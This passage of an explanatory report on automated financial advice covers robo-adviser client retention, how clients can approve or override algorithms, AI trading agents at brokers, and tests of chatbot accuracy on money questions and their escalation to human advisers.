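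In the model, the client's alternative to the service earns a steady return, so a fall in the whole market makes the service look worse than the alternative. In reality, investments Helen chose herself might well have fallen too. If she blames the algorithm for a fall that hit nearly every investor, an adviser who explains that the whole market fell corrects her mistake. An adviser who only tells her not to worry could be just as effective at keeping her as a client without improving her understanding.

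The estimates of 20 and 12 years are also rough. The reported standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 10 to 50 years for a stronger adviser and 9 to 17 years for a weaker one. The intervals overlap, so the data support the idea of greater initial confidence much better than any particular number of years.

Long-standing clients have seen more results, so one bad month should affect them less. In the 2023 draft, their departures barely rose after a market fall. But in the 2025 version, which used clients' own returns instead, long-standing clients of weaker advisers reacted almost as strongly as newer ones, with monthly departures rising by 0.14 points compared with 0.16. The 2025 introduction describes the adviser's effect as greater among newer clients, but the results show that a stronger adviser made more difference to long-standing clients after a loss. Learning may explain some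 of these results, but not all of them.

### Contact before a loss and after it

Vanguard's meeting records show that the stronger advisers spent an average of 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for the weaker advisers. The difference came from meetings that the advisers arranged, since clients of both groups asked for about the same amount of time. Most of the contact took place outside the quarterly, half-yearly and annual check-ins that the firm required, so the weaker advisers seem to have held the required check-ins but done less beyond them.

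Stronger advisers met clients more often in ordinary times. Weaker advisers became more active after returns turned bad, but they still lost more clients than the stronger advisers did. Greig and colleagues conclude that the stronger advisers had built clients' confidence in advance, so fewer clients panicked when markets fell.

Clients' use of the website fits this interpretation. Clients with weaker advisers spent about 467 minutes a year on it, compared with 401 for those with stronger advisers, and logged in disproportionately often during market falls. They may have been looking for an explanation they had not received.

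The timing of the calls is weaker evidence than the comparison of advisers, because Vanguard assigned advisers almost at random but did not assign meetings that way. Calls after a loss may go mostly to clients who are already thinking of leaving. Many of them will leave even if the call helps, and some might have left sooner without it. Advisers who arrange more meetings may also explain things better, in which case telling a poor communicator to hold more meetings would achieve little.

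A firm could test which kind of human contact keeps more clients by randomly dividing its new clients into three groups. It would offer the first group an extra meeting in the first few months, the second a call after the next market fall, and the third neither, then compare how many clients in each group stay. The third group would show whether either kind of contact works.

Vanguard had exit interviews for more than 95% of the clients who left. The most common reason for leaving, at 29%, was wanting to manage their own money, and another 6% disagreed with the investment approach. Clients of weaker advisers mentioned both reasons more often, while clients of stronger advisers were more likely to cite costs and performance. Weaker advisers' clients were also 50% more likely to keep their money with Vanguard and manage it themselves. Apparently they still trusted the company but did not trust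 its automated service.

Clients who cite cost can compare it with what other services charge, and a stronger adviser may have helped people understand what they were paying for. But some clients who left to manage their own money may have been right to leave, especially if they had learned from the service to hold a few cheap index funds.

### What the reassurance was worth

In the model, an adviser can also keep clients by raising the steady benefit they get from the service apart from its returns. This benefit could include help with tax, less unease about an algorithm, or the comfort of having someone look after them. The researchers chose the parameter values that best reproduced how many clients remained in each of the first 15 months, among those with stronger and weaker advisers and with good and bad returns.

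Greig and colleagues estimate that the benefit of a stronger adviser is equivalent to an extra return of 0.3% a year. On Helen's £20,000 that would be £60, about the same as Vanguard's fee for an account of that size. They observe that the service may feel free to a client with a stronger adviser.

Confidence about future returns contributed little to this. Giving a weaker adviser's client only the initial confidence of a stronger adviser's client would be worth a one-off sum of about 0.4% of her starting wealth, while giving her only the greater steady benefit would be worth 8.9%. Most of the value therefore seems to come from how clients feel about the service. Yang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about the bankers at the German savings bank.

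The 0.3% is a value the researchers inferred from the fact that clients stayed, not money that anyone received. They assumed that people who stay longer must be getting something they value. If an adviser talked a client out of a sensible decision to leave, the model would count this as a benefit to the client. The estimate is also imprecise. If the figures for the two kinds of adviser are independent, their standard errors imply a range from about −0.2% to +0.8% a year. The errors may well be positively correlated, which would narrow that range.

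The firm's gain is easier to define because it comes from earning fees for longer. In the model, the present value of those fees rises from 1.95% of a client's assets with a weaker adviser to 2.11% with a stronger one. The gain is given as 0.26 points in the paper's introduction, but the results show 0.16. On the average account of about $758,000, 0.16 points is worth about $1,200 over the whole relationship. On an account the size of Helen's, it is worth £32. If an adviser's time costs £1 a minute, as in the earlier review example, the stronger advisers' extra 18 minutes a year would cost more than that within two years. Personal contact could therefore be profitable for a firm with wealthy clients but unprofitable with the people who can least afford advice.

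### Stronger and weaker advisers, but never no adviser

Every client in the comparison had a human adviser. The study shows that some advisers keep more clients than others, but not how many clients would have stayed without an adviser.

In the 2023 draft, Greig and colleagues treated clients of weaker advisers as closer to users of a fully automated service, and clients of stronger advisers as closer to those with a traditional human adviser. That is a considerable stretch, since even the weaker advisers spent nearly two hours a year with each client. In the 2025 version, they state that they compared kinds of adviser because they had no experiment in which some clients had a human adviser and others did not.

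The missing group matters because the 3.8-point difference after three years could have two causes, alone or together. Stronger advisers may have persuaded people to stay who would otherwise have left. Weaker advisers, perhaps by explaining the software badly, may have driven away people who would have been content with it alone. If weaker advisers are the cause, a firm might keep as many clients by removing them as by hiring more people.

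The results also may not apply to people who choose a fully automated service. Vanguard's clients had signed up for a service that included a human adviser, and many were at or near retirement, with large sums invested. A 25-year-old who invests £50 a month through an app may not want a call, and would lose much less by leaving after a bad month.

### Who gains from hybrid advice

Whether clients should stay depends on what the service does for them. In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) studied 55,202 Vanguard clients who joined between 2015 and 2017 and stayed for at least six months. They compared each client's portfolio one month before joining and six months after.

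| Average per client | Before joining | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Fund holdings in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Fund holdings in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Annual fund costs | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The new portfolios were 15.8% less volatile, and their expected return was only slightly lower. As a result, the Sharpe ratio, which measures expected return above that of a safe investment per unit of risk, rose by 16.1%. Clients paid less for their funds, but they also paid a new advisory fee of up to 0.30% a year. For a client on the full fee, the total cost rose from about 0.23% to 0.40%, so most clients were getting better diversification and convenience rather than lower costs.

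These figures also cast doubt on an assumption in the retention model. Greig and colleagues assumed an advantage of about 2.5 percentage points a year for the service because its clients had earned that much more than people who managed their own money, some of whom held only cash. Rossi and Utkus compared the same people before and after they joined, and found that expected returns were slightly lower afterward and risk was much lower. A client who stays because she expects the service to earn her more may therefore be mistaken, even if its portfolio suits her.

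The gains varied widely between clients. Those who gained most had previously held few equities, few international investments and few index funds. Rossi and Utkus used a machine-learning method that combines many simple decision rules to find what best predicted the improvement in a client's Sharpe ratio. The proportion of the portfolio already in equities accounted for 78% of the method's predictive power. Clients who already held a cheap, diversified mix of funds had much less to gain.

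Clients also spent about six fewer hours a year on the firm's website, a saving Rossi and Utkus value at roughly $450. That estimate leaves out meetings with advisers, which took about two hours a year in Greig and colleagues' data, so the net saving was probably closer to four hours.

People who stood to gain more were more likely to join and less likely to leave, which suggests that the service did not survive mainly by keeping clients it could not help. Human advisers may also have encouraged people to join. The chance of joining was seven or eight percentage points higher when an adviser scheduled an appointment in the month a person began to enrol, but appointments that clients scheduled made no clear difference. In their 2020 draft, Rossi and Utkus wrote that human involvement raised sign-up "dramatically". By 2024 they said only that it may play a role. The later wording is more reasonable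 because advisers may have contacted the people who already seemed most likely to join.

Rossi and Utkus call their findings descriptive rather than causal, since clients chose whether and when to join. Their measure of benefit also covers only investments held at Vanguard. Helen, with all her savings in cash, looks like the kind of client who would gain most on that measure, because it leaves out her credit card debt. If nobody asks about the debt, an adviser who persuades her to stay invested prolongs the cost of leaving it unpaid. Vanguard's advisers did help clients with debt, so an early meeting could have uncovered a problem like hers. Neither study measured how often meetings uncovered such problems.

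### Pay for keeping clients

A client has less reason to trust an adviser's reassurance if the adviser earns more when the client stays. In August 2025 the SEC announced a settlement with Vanguard's advisory arm over the same service. The agency found that from August 2020 to December 2023, bonuses, pay rises and sometimes promotions gave advisers a financial incentive to recommend that clients enrol and remain. The firm disclosed possible bonuses to clients in one document but stated in others that advisers received no additional compensation. It paid a $19.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

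The conduct began more than two years after the period that Greig and colleagues studied, so it does not show that money motivated the stronger advisers in their data. But it is a reason for firms to be careful about judging advisers by retention. An adviser paid to keep Helen as a client has a reason to call her before a market fall and explain how the portfolio works, which may well help her. The adviser has no financial reason, though, to tell her to withdraw £6,000 and pay off her card.

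## What happens when clients can approve, adjust or override the algorithm

Helen can withdraw £6,000 and pay off her card without waiting for an adviser to suggest it, because the money is hers. Beyond that, services differ in how much control they give clients. Some ask for approval before every trade, while others ask once and then trade for years without asking again. Control might make clients more willing to use an algorithm, and it might separately raise or lower their returns.

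### Four ways to share control

| Design | What the client sees | How often the client must decide | Mistakes it can stop | Mistakes it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every trade | Each proposed trade before it happens | At every trade | A wrong amount or an unwanted product, if the client notices | Harm from sound trades left unapproved, and faults the client cannot recognise |
| Adjustment within limits | The recommendation and how far it can move | At each new recommendation | A small mismatch with the client's wishes | Errors larger than the limit, and poor adjustments inside it |
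| Right to pause or withdraw | Trades and results afterwards | Only when the client wants to intervene | The continuation of a fault the client has spotted | The first loss, and panic selling |
| Standing permission | The instruction and its limits, then a record of trades | Once, then when the instruction needs changing | Trades outside the limits, if the software enforces them | Bad trades inside the limits, and instructions that are out of date |

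Services often combine these designs. Helen gave her robo-adviser standing permission but can withdraw at any time. When her shares grew to 65% of the portfolio, the software sold £1,200 of them without asking. If the firm had needed her approval, she might have been too busy to answer or unwilling to sell shares that had just done well, which would have left her with more risk than she had agreed to.

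Letting her adjust the recommendation within limits would help her less than it appears to. Suppose she could move the recommended 60% in shares up or down by 5 percentage points. The firm's more cautious scoring rule would have given her 40%, but she could go no lower than 55%.

### Letting people adjust an imperfect forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would use an algorithm they knew to be imperfect if they could change its output. In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model's forecasts, and the researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5. The second study repeated the task online with 816 people and a maximum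 bonus of $0.50.

The researchers randomly assigned how much each participant could change the model's forecasts. Before starting, most participants then chose between using their own forecasts and the model's.

| Study | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 32% |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| 1 | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
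| 2 | None | 47% |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

Participants found being able to adjust a forecast by up to 2 percentiles almost as attractive as being able to adjust it by up to 10. On average, those with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecast by only 1.3 percentiles, and those with the 10-percentile limit moved it by only 5.

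In both studies, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than people with an all-or-nothing choice. They did better because more of them used the model, and there was little sign that their changes improved its forecasts. The third study, with 818 online participants, separated the effect of using the model from the effect of adjusting it by assigning everyone a method for the first ten forecasts. People who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged did about as well as those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and significantly better than those who could change them freely.

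Participants then saw their results and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who made limited adjustments to the model's forecasts were wrong by an average of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model's forecasts unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted them freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts. Because people chose their own method, these averages partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But the researchers had randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better.

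People who had been able to adjust the model were also more willing to give up that control later. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. However, the people who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not yet seen their own mistakes.

The same team replicated the main result with a different forecasting task. They also found that people were still indifferent to how much control they had when the limit was on the number of forecasts they could overrule. In a further experiment, the option to adjust forecasts raised the share of people choosing an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. People therefore seem to want some control over any fallible adviser, human or machine.

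Letting clients make small adjustments seems to help a firm with a good algorithm win clients without losing much accuracy. It should attract clients just as well for a firm with a bad algorithm, and those clients could do little to correct its recommendations. Dietvorst and colleagues also note that larger changes may improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. Helen's debt is that kind of information, and a slider that changes her allocation to shares by a few points gives her nowhere to enter it.

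### Savers who could ignore their robo-adviser

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studied clients who kept full control of real savings. In August 2017, a large French asset manager added a robo-adviser to its workplace savings plans. The software proposed a mix of funds and put it in place if the saver agreed. When the portfolio later drifted too far from that mix, the software emailed the saver and proposed trades to restore it. The trades went ahead only if the saver logged in and accepted them.

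The researchers followed about 14,600 people who joined and compared them with a sample of people who began signing up but then declined. Joining was associated with more attention. Savers who joined logged in about 0.28 more times a month, against an average of about one, and the increase lasted beyond the month they joined. They also changed their portfolios more often, almost entirely in response to the software's proposals.

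Savers received an alert in 8.6% of months, or about once a year. They rebalanced after about 44% of alerts, and when they did, they followed the proposal 85% of the time. During the market falls of late 2018 and early 2020, they rebalanced after only 22.5% of alerts, compared with 48% at other times. Restoring the asset mix after a fall usually means buying shares when many people least want to.

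Returns after fees for savers who joined rose by about 2.6 percentage points a year relative to those who declined. Part of the gain came from holding more in shares. To isolate the effect of later rebalancing, Bianchi and Brière compared the joiners with decliners whose portfolios already resembled the software's proposal, and still found a difference of about 1.2 points. That is a large gain from rebalancing when the average portfolio had only 22% in shares. The savers who joined may have differed from the others in ways the data do not record, although comparisons with two other groups gave similar overall results.

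The researchers also calculated that savers would have earned only slightly more if the software had made every proposed trade immediately. The difference is 0.025 percentage points a year in the paper's introduction and 0.054 in its detailed results. The cumulative returns, 12.85% with automatic trading and 12.61% without, fit the larger figure better. That figure would be worth about £11 a year on Helen's £20,000.

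The effect of keeping control varied widely around the average. The worst-affected 5% of savers gave up at least 2.9 points a year, while the 5% who benefited most gained at least 1.3 points. Anyone who delays a trade will sometimes benefit by luck, so the gains do not show that these savers knew better than the software.

Giving savers control did little harm in the French study, partly because those who did nothing stayed invested. In the exercise by Lambrecht and colleagues, however, people who never acted on the advice stayed in cash. The harm from asking for approval therefore depends heavily on whether the money is invested while the client has not responded. The French study cannot show whether control attracted savers to the service, because the firm offered no fully automatic version. Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager whose accounts supplied the data.

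### Diversification and peer-to-peer loans

The French savers chose between funds, so most of them had little need to spread their money across more companies. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied an interactive portfolio tool offered by an Indian broker, some of whose customers did have that need. According to Bianchi and Brière's summary, the tool led poorly diversified investors to hold more stocks, and they benefited, but investors who were already diversified did not benefit. The study is better evidence of whom such a tool helps than of whether clients should overrule it.

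Ge and colleagues (2021) studied investors who changed how much they used a robo-adviser for peer-to-peer lending, in which people lend to one another through an online platform. Bianchi and Brière cite this work as evidence that a client's interference can harm performance. Investors have many chances to misjudge a lending algorithm, because even a well-chosen set of loans will include some defaults. In the French plans, by contrast, a saver who ignored one alert usually stayed fairly close to the recommended portfolio.

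### How often to ask about risk

A client can also override a robo-adviser indirectly, by changing the risk tolerance it works from. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, built a mathematical model of how often a service should ask about it. A change in income or education can alter how much risk a client wants, and the software cannot know until it asks. But when it does ask, the answer also reflects the client's mood. After poor returns she overstates her dislike of risk, and after good returns she understates it:

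stated risk aversion = true risk aversion × e^(−β·r)

Here r is the average monthly amount by which the market has beaten expectations since the last contact, and β is how strongly the client's mood follows the market. The more risk-averse the client says she is, the less the software invests in shares.

Suppose Helen's true risk aversion justifies 60% in shares, and β is 4. Last month the market returned 5 percentage points less than expected. If the firm asks about her risk aversion every month, she overstates it by 22% and ends up with about 49% in shares. If it asks every four months and the other three months' returns were as expected, r is only −1.25 points, and she ends up with about 57%.

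Waiting therefore dilutes her mood, but it also leaves the software with older information. In simplified notation, Capponi and colleagues approximate the average error in the software's estimate of her risk tolerance as

error ≈ 0.8 × [(1 − q)·m + q·√(m² + s²)]

with m = β·σ ÷ √φ and q = p·(φ − 1) ÷ 2

Contacts with the client are φ months apart. The error from the client's mood, m, shrinks as φ grows and is larger when the market's monthly volatility, σ, is high. The average chance, q, that the client's circumstances have changed since the last contact grows with φ. It also depends on p, the chance of a change in any one month. The typical size of such a change is s.

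The table uses values from the paper's illustrations: a β of 4, volatility of 20% a year (about 5.8% a month), a 5% monthly chance of a change and an s of 0.64.

| Time between contacts | Error from mood (m) | Chance of a missed change (q) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.23 | 0% | 18% |
| 4 months | 0.12 | 7.5% | 12% |
| 12 months | 0.07 | 27.5% | 18% |

With these values, asking every month is about as bad as asking once a year, and the best interval is about four months. For a client who should have 60% in shares, an error of 18% means her allocation is about 11 percentage points too high or too low, and an error of 12% means it is off by about 7 points. The firm should ask as often as possible if the client's mood never affected her answers, and only once if her circumstances never changed.

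Some firms already limit these changes. Capponi and colleagues quote guidelines from Wealthfront, a US robo-adviser, which let clients change their risk score only once a month and encouraged anyone who attempted more than three changes in a year to try another manager.

The four-month figure is an illustration, not a rule for real clients. Waiting helps in the model because clients respond to average returns over the period since the last contact. Someone who reacts mainly to last week's headlines would give an answer just as distorted after a year as after a month. The model also treats an override prompted by recent returns as a bias, so it doesn't account for a client who realises after a loss that the firm misjudged her from the start.

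Contact in this model only collects a new risk score. The advisers at Vanguard could also use a meeting to explain a market fall, which might calm a client before she asked for a change. A fully automated service could at least ask often about debts and plans, and less often about comfort with risk, which a bad month in the market is more likely to distort. Helen's plan to buy a flat within eighteen months is a good reason to cut her shares immediately, whatever her mood.

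### Agents that clients direct themselves

With a robo-adviser, the firm designs the algorithm and decides how much control to offer. Some US brokers now let clients direct their own AI agents, and the client decides how closely to supervise them. Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents in May 2026. The Information reported that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, and that those using them were largely experimenting. By 29 September the number of accounts had passed 150,000, according to Robinhood (2026). The company then announced agents built into its own app. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that these would be available to millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models.

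The agent trades from a separate account that the customer funds. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that an outside agent can read balances and transactions in all of a customer's Robinhood accounts but can place trades only in this one. The separate account therefore limits the money at risk much better than the information the agent can see.

Approval has become more prominent since the launch. In May, Robinhood (2026) said that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes approval of each trade as the default for the agents built into the app. Customers can still tell an agent to trade without asking. Robinhood also plans a feature that lets agents research and trade continuously or on a schedule, which would be hard to combine with approval of every order.

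Public, another US broker, relies more on standing permission. According to Public (2026), the investor writes an instruction in ordinary language, answers follow-up questions and activates the agent, which runs on Public's own platform. In one example, the agent invests any money above $20,000 in the investor's current account. The investor can read a log of every action and pause, edit or stop the agent at any time. But the rule would also invest money set aside for a tax bill, and stopping the agent afterwards would not undo the purchase.

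Finder's *What happens to your money* describes a mistake by an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, which was not connected to a brokerage account. In February 2026 the bot tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars according to the bot. A cap on the size of each transaction would have blocked the transfer even if nobody had been watching. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets customers set such caps for their agents.

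Finder also compared the terms of five platforms and found that all of them leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. At Robinhood, customers bear this risk even for trades they didn't approve, so switching off approvals saves time but doesn't shift any risk to the broker. Helen is better protected because the firm behind her robo-adviser must ensure that its advice suits her.

### Approval when requests are frequent

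A client who approves a trade without reading it has given permission but has not checked the trade. The French savers received about one alert a year and still left more than half unanswered. A client whose agent trades all day would have far more to check. Spending half a minute on each of 20 trades would take ten minutes a day, or about 42 hours over a year of 250 trading days. Spending three seconds on each would take only about four hours a year, but the client would hardly have time to read the name of the share and the amount. Even professional reviewers, who are paid to check, miss errors when they have too many cases.

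Even clients who review each trade carefully can miss a problem that builds up across many trades. An agent might propose 20 purchases of $100 in the same company's shares over a few days. Each looks harmless, but together they put $2,000 into one company. The client would have a better chance of noticing if the approval screen also showed the total holding after the trade.

Limits do not depend on the client's attention in the same way. The most an agent can spend before the client next looks is

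largest trade × trades per day × days between checks

An agent limited to $100 a trade and 20 trades a day could trade $14,000 between weekly checks, assuming seven days of trading. If its separate account holds $2,000 and it cannot borrow, it can buy only $2,000 of shares unless it sells something first. For most people, the amount they put into the account probably matters more than how diligently they approve what the agent does.

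Approval is more useful when requests are rare enough to stand out. A client could let an agent make small, routine trades alone, but require it to ask before buying a new kind of asset or selling a large holding. FINRA, the US broker regulator, recommends that brokers track what agents do and work out where human oversight is needed, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

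A rule that flags unusual trades will not catch an agent that has misunderstood its instruction and makes ordinary-looking trades in the wrong fund. To catch that mistake, the client needs a regular summary that compares the trades with the original instruction, and has to read it soon enough to act. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

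## Chatbot errors, misplaced trust and transfer to a person

A chatbot's answer to a money question is harder for a client to check than an agent's trade, where the client can at least see which share is involved and the amount, because a wrong or incomplete answer can read as smoothly as a sound one. A person at the firm can correct the answer only if the client asks for help or something in the conversation triggers an escalation.

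### How a chatbot differs from a questionnaire

A firm can check its robo-adviser's form for missing questions, but a chatbot has no fixed form to check. If Helen asks where to invest £20,000 and doesn't mention her credit card debt, it will come up only if the chatbot raises it. A good chatbot may well do so, which would make it more useful than a form without a question about debt.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing, and kept the prompts of 952. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount. The researchers gave the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and simulated the lives of people who followed its advice every year from age 22.

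The advice was largely sound. Almost everyone in the simulation had savings of more than $10,000 by age 30, and most of the risky investments were in diversified share funds. The model's replies also covered subjects that people had left out. About 84% of the replies mentioned keeping money within easy reach, a subject that 6% of the people who wrote to it had raised. Two other models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar results. However, the simulated people could not borrow, so the study did not test whether a model would detect a debt like Helen's.

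GPT-5.2 also recommended more shares to men than to women. About two-thirds of the difference came from what men and women wrote, and the rest remained when the researchers changed only the stated gender in the prompt. Longer, more structured prompts improved the advice on spending, but people who can write such prompts probably need less help.

### How accurate the answers are

Early tests found serious weaknesses in chatbots' investment advice. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 and early versions of Gemini and Copilot how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. More than 93% of the money the chatbots allocated to shares went to US companies, compared with 59% in a global index fund. The chatbots also put over half of the portfolio into individual shares or actively managed funds. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed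 similar faults. When the researchers told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification, the US portion fell only to about 80%.

Those models are now several generations old. In July 2026 Saturn, a UK company that builds tools for financial advisers, commissioned a much larger test. An experienced paraplanner, who prepares research and reports for advisers, put 121 UK money questions to 18 models, five times each. According to Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*, the 17 current models got 43% of answers fully right. The share was 54% for simple questions and 12% for hard ones with several steps. Paid models scored about 51% and free ones 37%.

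Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, with 61%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna led the free models with 44%. Both companies have since released successors to these models.

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) presented the other 57% as wrong answers, but an answer could fail Saturn's test by omitting a single figure, deadline, rule or warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential. Saturn's customers are financial advisers, so the company benefits if people doubt chatbots.

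Some omissions matter as much as false statements. The advice from one free model was to pay off the debts with the highest interest rates first, with no warning that unpaid rent or council tax can have much worse consequences than credit card debt. Someone who followed that advice could lose their home while paying off a card. Other answers were false, including one about pensions that could have led to a tax charge of up to £17,500.

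A 2026 test by the UK consumer organisation Which? put 15 questions to the free versions of five tools. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, with 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, with 58%. These percentages are converted from average marks out of 20 that gave some credit for partly correct answers, so they cannot be compared directly with Saturn's pass rates. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said its own tests with search switched on gave different results.

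Which? found that ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist, and that two tools quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. The tools tended to give information for Americans unless the question mentioned the UK. In an earlier test, Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. The allowance was £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure. A questionnaire could prevent that error by limiting the amount a client can enter.

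### When the client's own answer is unreliable

A chatbot can get its facts right and still give unstable advice, because people describe themselves inconsistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take. In 2009, 41% chose a different one of the four possible answers.

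The researchers took 800 of these households and asked seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, what share of each household's financial assets to put in stocks. They asked once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping everything else the same. For people whose answer had changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, which would be £4,800 to £7,000 of Helen's £20,000. Repeating the same prompt moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

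The 2008 financial crisis happened between the two surveys, so some people probably changed their minds for good reason. But the models' advice was about as unstable for a second group, who rated their willingness to take risk twice in six months with no crisis in between.

The models react strongly because they weight the risk answer so heavily. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four OpenAI models build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. In most of the models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the power to predict the allocation, and income for very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, weighted the client's details more evenly.

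Advice should respond to a client's attitude to risk, but a single answer is only a rough measure of it. A standard method from the theory of psychological tests combines the answer with what the client's other details predict:

estimated attitude = predicted attitude + λ × (answer − predicted attitude)

λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the answer's reliability, measured by how closely people's two answers agree, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that age, income and other facts predict. In the US survey ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ was 0.33. If Helen's circumstances predict an answer of 2 on the four-point scale and she answers 3, the best estimate is about 2.33.

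By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. That result assumes that a model told to treat the answer as very reliable responds as it would to the client's true attitude. It also depends on how reliable the answer is. If ρ were 0.8, higher than for any single question the researchers knew of, the models would have moved their advice only 1.1 to 1.5 times as far as they should have. Human advisers who rely on one answer would have the same problem.

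Bakshi and colleagues then tested two remedies on 200 of the households. In one version of the test, a client changed an answer by mistake, and in another the client changed it deliberately. A good remedy would respond only to the deliberate change.

| What the model did | Change in advice after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
|---|---|---|
| Advised at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
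| Advised after a note that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Asked one clarifying question first | 1.9 points | 112% |

The note made the models less responsive to everyone. In the main test, it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for people who had said they would take no financial risk at all. The clarifying question worked much better because it gave the models new information. However, the question and the client's clear reply were both scripted. A real client may not know which answer she meant, and may then need to talk through a loss in pounds with an adviser.

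### Why over-reliance is a problem too

Algorithm aversion leads some people to reject good advice. Over-reliance means following automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Chatbots make over-reliance easy because they are free, quick and fluent.

The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reported a survey of 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40, carried out on 24 July 2026. All of them owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based on AI alone. Nearly a third mistakenly expected compensation if the advice went wrong.

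The 56% is not directly comparable with the 26% of UK adults who, according to Mills, trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. The FCA surveyed younger people with an interest in investing, and its figure measures trust in AI tools in general, not trust in them for advice.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes does not always make people careful. In the FCA survey, 73% knew that AI could give inaccurate information and 38% would accept a decision based on AI alone, so at least 11% of respondents must have held both views. The survey measured opinions, not what people did with their money.

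Disclaimers may not change this much. About 95% of the recommendations that Winder and colleagues collected from older models carried one. A warning on nearly every answer cannot help readers tell good answers from bad ones, though the study did not test how readers responded.

In an experiment in late 2024, people could not tell a chatbot's good financial advice from its bad advice. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, asked participants to play investors with particular preferences. A chatbot built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small Meta model, interviewed each participant and then discussed four shares with them. Participants ranked the shares, and the researchers compared their rankings with an expert's on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (full agreement).

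When the chatbot had understood participants' preferences, their rankings of the shares scored an average of 0.48 for agreement with the expert's. When it had misunderstood them, the average was −0.23, so the conversation seems to have steered people towards the wrong shares. A version that did not use their preferences scored 0.11, yet participants trusted it about as much as the personalised one. They were also more willing to use a chatbot with an outgoing personality than a conscientious one, although their rankings were further from the expert's with the outgoing one (0.12 compared with 0.26). With about 30 people in each comparison, this difference in scores could be chance. Current models are much more capable, but a better model does not give clients the knowledge to recognise the errors that remain.

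The same person can be averse to one form of automated advice and rely too much on another. Helen might refuse a robo-adviser that charges a fee and must check that its advice is suitable for her, then follow a free chatbot that has no such duty. Making automated advice seem friendlier could make her more willing to use the robo-adviser, but also more likely to follow the chatbot.

### How a transfer to a person works

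Suppose Helen tells her bank's chatbot to put £20,000 into a share fund, then mentions that she is struggling with her card payments. As an authorised firm's chatbot, it can hand the conversation over to a person. A general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody to transfer her to and can only suggest that she consult a professional.

1. **Trigger.** The mention of payment difficulties meets one of the bank's rules for escalation. The chatbot tells Helen that it is passing her to an adviser and how long she will wait.
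2. **Pause.** The software holds the £20,000 investment and stops advising on it. It should not freeze everything, because a missed card payment or rent transfer would add to her problems.
3. **Summary.** The adviser receives Helen's request, the facts she gave, the chatbot's advice so far and the reason for the transfer.
4. **Qualified person.** The bank sends the case to someone who can deal with debt as well as investments, or to two people who share the same notes. An adviser who can discuss only funds might restart the investment and leave the debt alone.
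5. **Reply.** The adviser asks what is missing, gives Helen an answer and tells her plainly if the chatbot's earlier advice was wrong. Otherwise she may go back to the old answer in her chat history.
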